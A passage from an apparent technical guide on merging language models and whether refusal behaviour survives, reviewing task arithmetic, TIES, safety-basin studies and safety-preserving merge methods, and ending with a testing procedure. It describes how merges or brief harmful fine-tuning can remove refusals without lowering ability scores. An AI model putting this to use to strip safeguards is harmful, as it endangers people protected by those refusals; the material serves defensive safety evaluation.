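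If dispositions are stored this way, the effect of fine-tuning data depends partly on the base model. The same data could shift one base model's goals and leave another's unchanged, even if the two models behaved alike before fine-tuning. A developer who replaces the base model should therefore repeat the tests of its goals, even if the fine-tuning data stay the same. Two runs are also not independent evidence about a recipe if one trained on text the other generated, because a shared goal may have been transmitted through that text.

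## Merging safety-tuned models

Averaging the weights of two language models usually works if both were fine-tuned from the same base model and usually fails if they were pretrained separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a neuron that responds to dates in the base model still does so in its fine-tuned copies, and averaging combines neurons with the same role. Neurons in separately pretrained models don't correspond in this way. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call a shared starting point the most important condition for merging language models.

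They support this with a bound on the rise in loss halfway between models A and B. If both models are at low points of the loss, the rise is at most

(L/8) · ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²,

where L is the steepest curvature in any direction. This is the earlier estimate dᵀHd/8 with the actual curvature replaced by the worst case. Fine-tuned copies lie close together, so the bound is smaller for them. It isn't a guarantee of a negligible rise, and some fine-tuned copies of BERT did end up in separate basins.

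Song and Zheng also write that a low-loss line between two models implies similar mechanisms, but the two-weight model described earlier is a counterexample. This inference is especially risky for people merging safety-tuned models, because they could mistake a low barrier for evidence that safety behavior will survive.

### Averages, task vectors and TIES

The basic methods date from 2022 and 2023. Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average several fine-tuned copies of one base model:

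θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/n.

A greedy version adds the copies one at a time and keeps each one only if the average does at least as well on held-out data.

Ilharco and colleagues then described each fine-tuned model by its task vector, the difference between its weights and those of the base model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write the method, called task arithmetic, as

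ΔW_i = W_i − W₀,  W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁ΔW₁ + … + αₙΔWₙ),

where W₀ is the base model, each α sets the share of one task vector and λ scales the total. With every α equal to 1/n and λ equal to 1, the result is the plain average. A negative α subtracts a task vector, which can remove an unwanted behavior.

Two task vectors can push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, tries to reduce this interference in three steps:

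1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, such as the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Choose signs.** For each weight, add up the remaining positive and negative changes, and keep only the changes on the side with the larger total.
3. **Merge.** Average what is left and add it to the base model.

Suppose model R is good at refusing, model C is good at classifying harmful requests, and each has only four weights. We keep the two largest changes in each task vector.

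| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of R | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Task vector of C | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| R after trimming | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C after trimming | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Merged change, plain average | 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| Merged change, TIES | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.075 |

The two models disagree about weight 1, and R wins because its change is larger. Only one of C's four changes reaches the merged model. (These figures divide by two throughout, as in Hitit and colleagues' formula. The original method divides only by the number of models that still contribute to a weight, which here would double the three remaining changes.)

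The experiments below also use DARE and SLERP. DARE drops a random part of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate, and DARE-TIES adds the sign step from TIES. SLERP interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, though the two paths are almost the same for models this close together.

### What merging achieves now

Merging has since become mainstream in language-model development, according to Song and Zheng, and merged models have topped public leaderboards. Hitit and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the AI company Cohere as part of the evidence that a merged model can keep much of what its specialized parent models do well, without surpassing them.

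Their own study tested six methods on models that other people had already fine-tuned for various purposes. They took two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random subsets of 2 to 12. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and every individual version, usually by less than 1% on average over 16 benchmarks. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the team kept only the top 10% of changes and then multiplied the average by 0.1.

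None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a developer could choose the merge that scores best on all of them without knowing whether it refuses such requests.

### Why a flat loss does not protect refusals

A toy case shows how averaging can remove a refusal without raising the loss. Define a model's refusal margin on a harmful request as its score for starting a refusal minus its score for starting to comply. The model refuses if the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is linear in the weights, and that it is +2 in model A and −3 in model B. In the average of the two models it is

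½ · 2 + ½ · (−3) = −0.5,

so the merged model complies. With a share λ of model A, the margin is 5λ − 3, and the merged model refuses only if λ is above 0.6.

The loss on ordinary text can stay flat all along this line, because the weights that set the margin may have no effect on other predictions. Even if the test text contained harmful requests, they would barely change the average loss. When the margin falls from +2 to −0.5, the probability of refusing drops from 88% to 38%, and the loss on that prediction rises from 0.13 to 0.97. If one in 10,000 predicted tokens were a decision about whether to refuse, the average loss would rise by less than 0.0001.

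Measuring the barrier on the harmful requests themselves doesn't solve the problem. Model B has a loss of 3.05 on them, so the mean loss of the two parents is 1.59. The merged model's loss of 0.97 is below that mean, so the barrier is zero. The barrier formula compares the merged model with an average that includes the unsafe parent, but a developer wants to know how it compares with the safe parent.

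In this linear case, merging two models that both refuse always gives a model that refuses. This can fail in real networks, which have several layers. Suppose another toy network has two routes to refusal. In each route, one weight turns a harmful request into a warning signal, and a second weight turns the signal into a refusal. Model A has weights of 2 on the first route and 0 on the second, and model B has the reverse, so each gets a total refusal signal of 2 × 2 = 4. If the pull toward complying is 2.5, each model refuses with a margin of 1.5. Averaging the models makes all four weights 1, so the total signal is 1 + 1 = 2, the margin is −0.5, and the merged model complies.

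### Merging with a model that does not refuse

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes the finding more broadly, saying that even merging two safety-tuned models could compromise safety. The two toy cases match these two descriptions. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating synthetic safety data and using it when deciding how much of each model to include.

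One bad parent model does not always make the merged model bad, though. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, to rate how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and another copy to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two copies with equal weight.

| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
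|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Although the rating copy refused almost nothing, the merged models refused nearly as often as the refusing copy. However, they lost the rating copy's ability to rate harm.

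The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusing copy had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts, as model R's did in the example above. The version of TIES described above ranks each model's changes only against that model's other changes when trimming, so trimming does not favor the longer task vector, although Choudhary and colleagues say it does.

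To test whether the longer task vector has more influence on the merged model, they trained a new refusing copy on only 9,000 examples, the same number as the rating copy. On its own, the new copy refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. Merging it with the rating copy by plain averaging lowered this to 58.8%, a loss of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for the original refusing copy. The DARE-TIES merge refused 29.2%. These results fit the explanation, although the new copy also refused less than the original before merging. Scaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would separate the two effects, but the team leaves that for later work.

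The length of the task vectors doesn't fully explain why the ratings failed. Even with equal amounts of data, no merged model rated more than 20.0% of the prompts correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. The original model scored 0.3%, so the measure must depend largely on whether a model gives a rating at all. The merged models may still be able to recognize harm but often fail to answer in the rating format.

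The team also looked for the attention heads that each model needs for its task. The averaged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing copy had needed, but only 13 of the 30 that only the rating copy had needed. Every merging method kept about half or more of the rating copy's essential heads, but none kept its accuracy. Finding the same heads in use after a merge is therefore not evidence that they still serve the same function.

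### Merging models or mixing their data

A developer who wants one model to be helpful, honest and harmless can train it on mixed data for all three aims, or train separate models and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups, trained one model on each group, and merged the five models. The table gives the relative gain over the original model, averaged over the three aims.

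| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.83% | +0.60% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| RESM, the team's own method | +14.97% | +3.36% |

RESM splits each task vector into components by singular value decomposition, keeps more of them in some layers than in others, and adjusts their strength. It beat the best data mixture on both models, but plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES did not. The results support careful merging, but not merging in general, as an alternative to mixing data.

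The averages also don't show where the gain comes from, because the harmlessness score combines Salad-Bench, which tests safety, with OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

| Model | Llama-3, Salad-Bench | Llama-3, OR-Bench | Mistral, Salad-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.16 | 26.97 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Best data mixture | 92.10 | 50.11 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
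| RESM | 89.92 | 69.27 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

On Llama-3, more than three quarters of RESM's total gain comes from harmlessness, and all of that comes from refusing fewer harmless requests, while the safety score fell by 1.2 points. A developer who cared most about harmful requests would prefer the data mixture for Llama-3 and the merged model for Mistral.

### Moving back toward the base model

Some developers merge an instruction-tuned model with its base model. Instruction tuning tends to make a model overconfident, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) shows that moving partway back toward the base model corrects much of this. For Gemma-3-12B, the model halfway between the two answered 44.1% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. Its gap between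 confidence and accuracy was 0.27, about half the instruction-tuned model's 0.53.

Its safety score counts against it. The team tested merges in steps of 0.1 on ToxiGen, a hate speech test (higher scores are safer), and on WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (lower scores are safer). IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma IFEval | Gemma WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B WMDP |
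|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The Gemma merge with nine tenths of its weight on the instruction-tuned model scores less than one point below that model on instruction following. On ToxiGen it scores 28 points lower, which erases about two thirds of the improvement from instruction tuning. The Qwen merge loses the entire improvement at the same weighting. Checking only accuracy and instruction following would not have revealed these losses.

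Hu and colleagues argue that merging with the base model, which they call a "Safety Floor," adds no new risk because the base model is already public. The results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges score 1.0 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the Qwen base model, and most merges score higher on WMDP than either parent, though these differences are small and may be noise. More importantly, a company would deploy the merge in place of the instruction-tuned model, so that model is the right comparison.

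Neither test measures refusals of harmful requests. The ToxiGen score also stays at exactly 43.2 from the base model to a share of 0.3, which suggests that the test has reached its lower limit there. The sweep is good evidence that a safety score can fall much faster than general ability along such a line, but it doesn't show how often the merged models would help with something dangerous.

Going past the instruction-tuned model, with a share above 1, doesn't reliably add safety either. In the same study, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at a share of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* describes a milder version that can work, called ExPO, which adds a task vector from a model aligned on a small amount of preference data. In one test of helpfulness, ExPO with 10% or 20% of the data matched a model trained on all of it. But *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When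 Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, finds that merging for alignment can degrade the text a model writes even when its overall scores improve.

### The safety basin

One finding seems to suggest that refusals will survive a merge. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* describes a "safety basin" around every safety-tuned model it examines, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers moved each model's weights in small steps along a random direction, scaled in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each step they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. Near the original model, this count hardly changed. Beyond a certain distance, safety collapsed abruptly, whereas general ability declined gradually from the start.

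"Basin" has a different meaning here from the one used so far. It describes refusals after random steps away from one model, rather than loss along the straight line between two trained models.

The difference matters because a random direction in a large network is almost perpendicular to any direction one might care about. For two random directions in a space with n dimensions, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* gives the typical cosine as

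√(2/(πn)).

A random change to a model's weights barely tests the direction in which a merge would move them. In a model with 7 billion weights, typically only about 0.00001 of a random step's length lies along the line to another fine-tuned model. A random step half as long as the whole weight vector therefore moves the model along that line by only about 0.000005 of the vector's length. If the other model's weights differ by 1%, it lies some 2,000 times as far along the line.

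The same researchers' fine-tuning results show how much the direction matters. Llama-2-7B-chat originally complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests. It complied with 85.2% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but still 0.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of direction systematically. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that safety stays completely unchanged in over 90% of random directions, up to a certain distance. In the worst direction they could find, every ability collapsed after a very short step. Directions produced by fine-tuning fell in between:

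- Toward an official long-context version of the same model, safety held about as well as in random directions.
- Toward a copy fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset Alpaca, the safe region was narrower.
- Toward a copy fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

The last of these is an example of the toy case in a real model. A model merged with that copy could pass every ability test but no longer refuse harmful requests. The safe region was also much smaller for Mistral than for Llama or Qwen.

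The landscape's flat floor and steep walls depend partly on the metric. When Chen and colleagues used probabilities instead of counting answers as right or wrong, the landscape became smooth. Refusal margins would produce the same pattern, since a margin can shrink from 2 to 0.1 without changing any refusals. The team doesn't think the metric fully explains the shape, because the models' wording often changed within the flat region while their answers stayed correct. Still, a merged model that refuses everything its parent refused may do so by a smaller margin, and further fine-tuning could then undo its refusals more easily.

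In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the safety basin narrow. They compared the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version with the directions of harmful fine-tuning. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the first direction but quickly became less safe along the others. During fine-tuning, their method penalizes any weight change perpendicular to the first direction. With up to 20% harmful examples in the training data, it lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing task accuracy.

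The team's explanation for why the method works is less convincing than the results. The team points out that harmful directions are nearly perpendicular to the aligned one, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.0085, and most random steps are harmless, so being perpendicular can't explain why a direction is dangerous. The aligned direction also can't be safe for its whole length, because the unaligned model lies at the other end. The Gemma merge lost 28 points within a tenth of the distance along the same kind of line.

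### Merging methods designed to preserve safety

Several methods use merging to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the task vectors of a model specialized in a technical field and a safety-tuned model with the same base. They report that the merged models are safer and remain useful in their field. *SafeMERGE* compares the fine-tuned model with a safety-tuned one layer by layer, and merges in the safety-tuned layer only where a cosine measure indicates that the fine-tuned layer has departed from safe behavior.

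SafePatching, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, tries to make a model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time:

1. Train one copy of the model to make harmful answers less likely, and subtract the original weights to get a safety patch.
2. Train another copy to give harmful answers, and subtract the original weights to get a patch against unnecessary refusals.
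3. Estimate which weights matter most to each patch. In choosing what to keep, favor those that matter to the safety patch but not to the other one.
4. Drop a random part of the remaining changes, scale up what is left, and add both patches to the original model.

Merging two patches into Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the success rate of jailbreaks on requests not used in training from 21.0% to 7.5%. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.0% to 3.3% on one test and from 4.7% to 2.3% on another, and general ability stayed about the same. The second patch comes from a model trained to comply with harmful requests, so a merge can include an unsafe model and still be safer than the original. The team found that standard merging methods, including averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, could not reconcile resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests.

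These methods all rely on a safety-tuned model or safety data to decide what to keep. They make a good merge more likely, but their results come from particular models and tests, so a new combination of models needs its own tests.

### Models without a common base

Much less is known about merging safety-tuned models from separate pretraining runs. A task vector records changes to particular weights, and those changes have no meaning in a network whose neurons have different roles. Hitit and colleagues leave such models out of their study because the models would need to be matched first.

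Li and Shen's mixed models lost much of what the original models could do, even after matching. The researchers did not test refusals, and no study appears to have measured safety in a merge of separately pretrained language models. Safety may suffer too, because separately pretrained models fail on different jailbreaks even after identical safety tuning. The weights behind their refusals may therefore differ in ways that matching can't fix.

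Merging across versions of a base model is easier if the developer made the new version by continuing to train the old one. The ParamΔ method adds the old version's instruction-tuning task vector to the new base model. Two generations of a model family can share a name and an architecture without sharing any weights, so a shared name doesn't mean that one was trained from the other. If two models have no common base, safety-tuning one of them on both models' tuning data is safer than averaging them.

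### A procedure for merging

1. **Confirm the shared ancestry.** Find the exact base checkpoint of each model and compare weights layer by layer. In Choudhary and colleagues' models, the cosine similarity to the base was above 0.9998 in every layer, while unrelated models score near zero in most of theirs. Record the length of each task vector as well, since a much longer one is likely to dominate.
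2. **Measure the loss along the line**, on varied text. A high barrier is a reason to stop. A low one only means that the merge is worth testing.
3. **Measure safety at several merge weights.** Include some close to the safer parent, such as 0.9 and 0.95, because the largest drop may come there. Test refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and resistance to jailbreaks separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.
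4. **Keep the test conditions the same for every model.** Use one chat format and one system prompt, and read some of the answers. When the Llama 2 base model received the chat version's format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt, and a keyword search counted this as a refusal.
5. **Compare the merge with both parents, prompt by prompt.** List the harmful requests that the safer parent refuses and the merge does not. The average of the two parents is the wrong standard, as the margins of +2 and −3 show.
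6. **Retest the final model on new prompts.** Choosing the best of ten merge weights on one test set favors whichever weight was lucky on that set. The jailbreaks should be new too, and written against the merged model. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, small random changes to the weights were enough to make many existing jailbreaks fail, so a merged model can resist its parents' jailbreaks and still be easy to attack with others.
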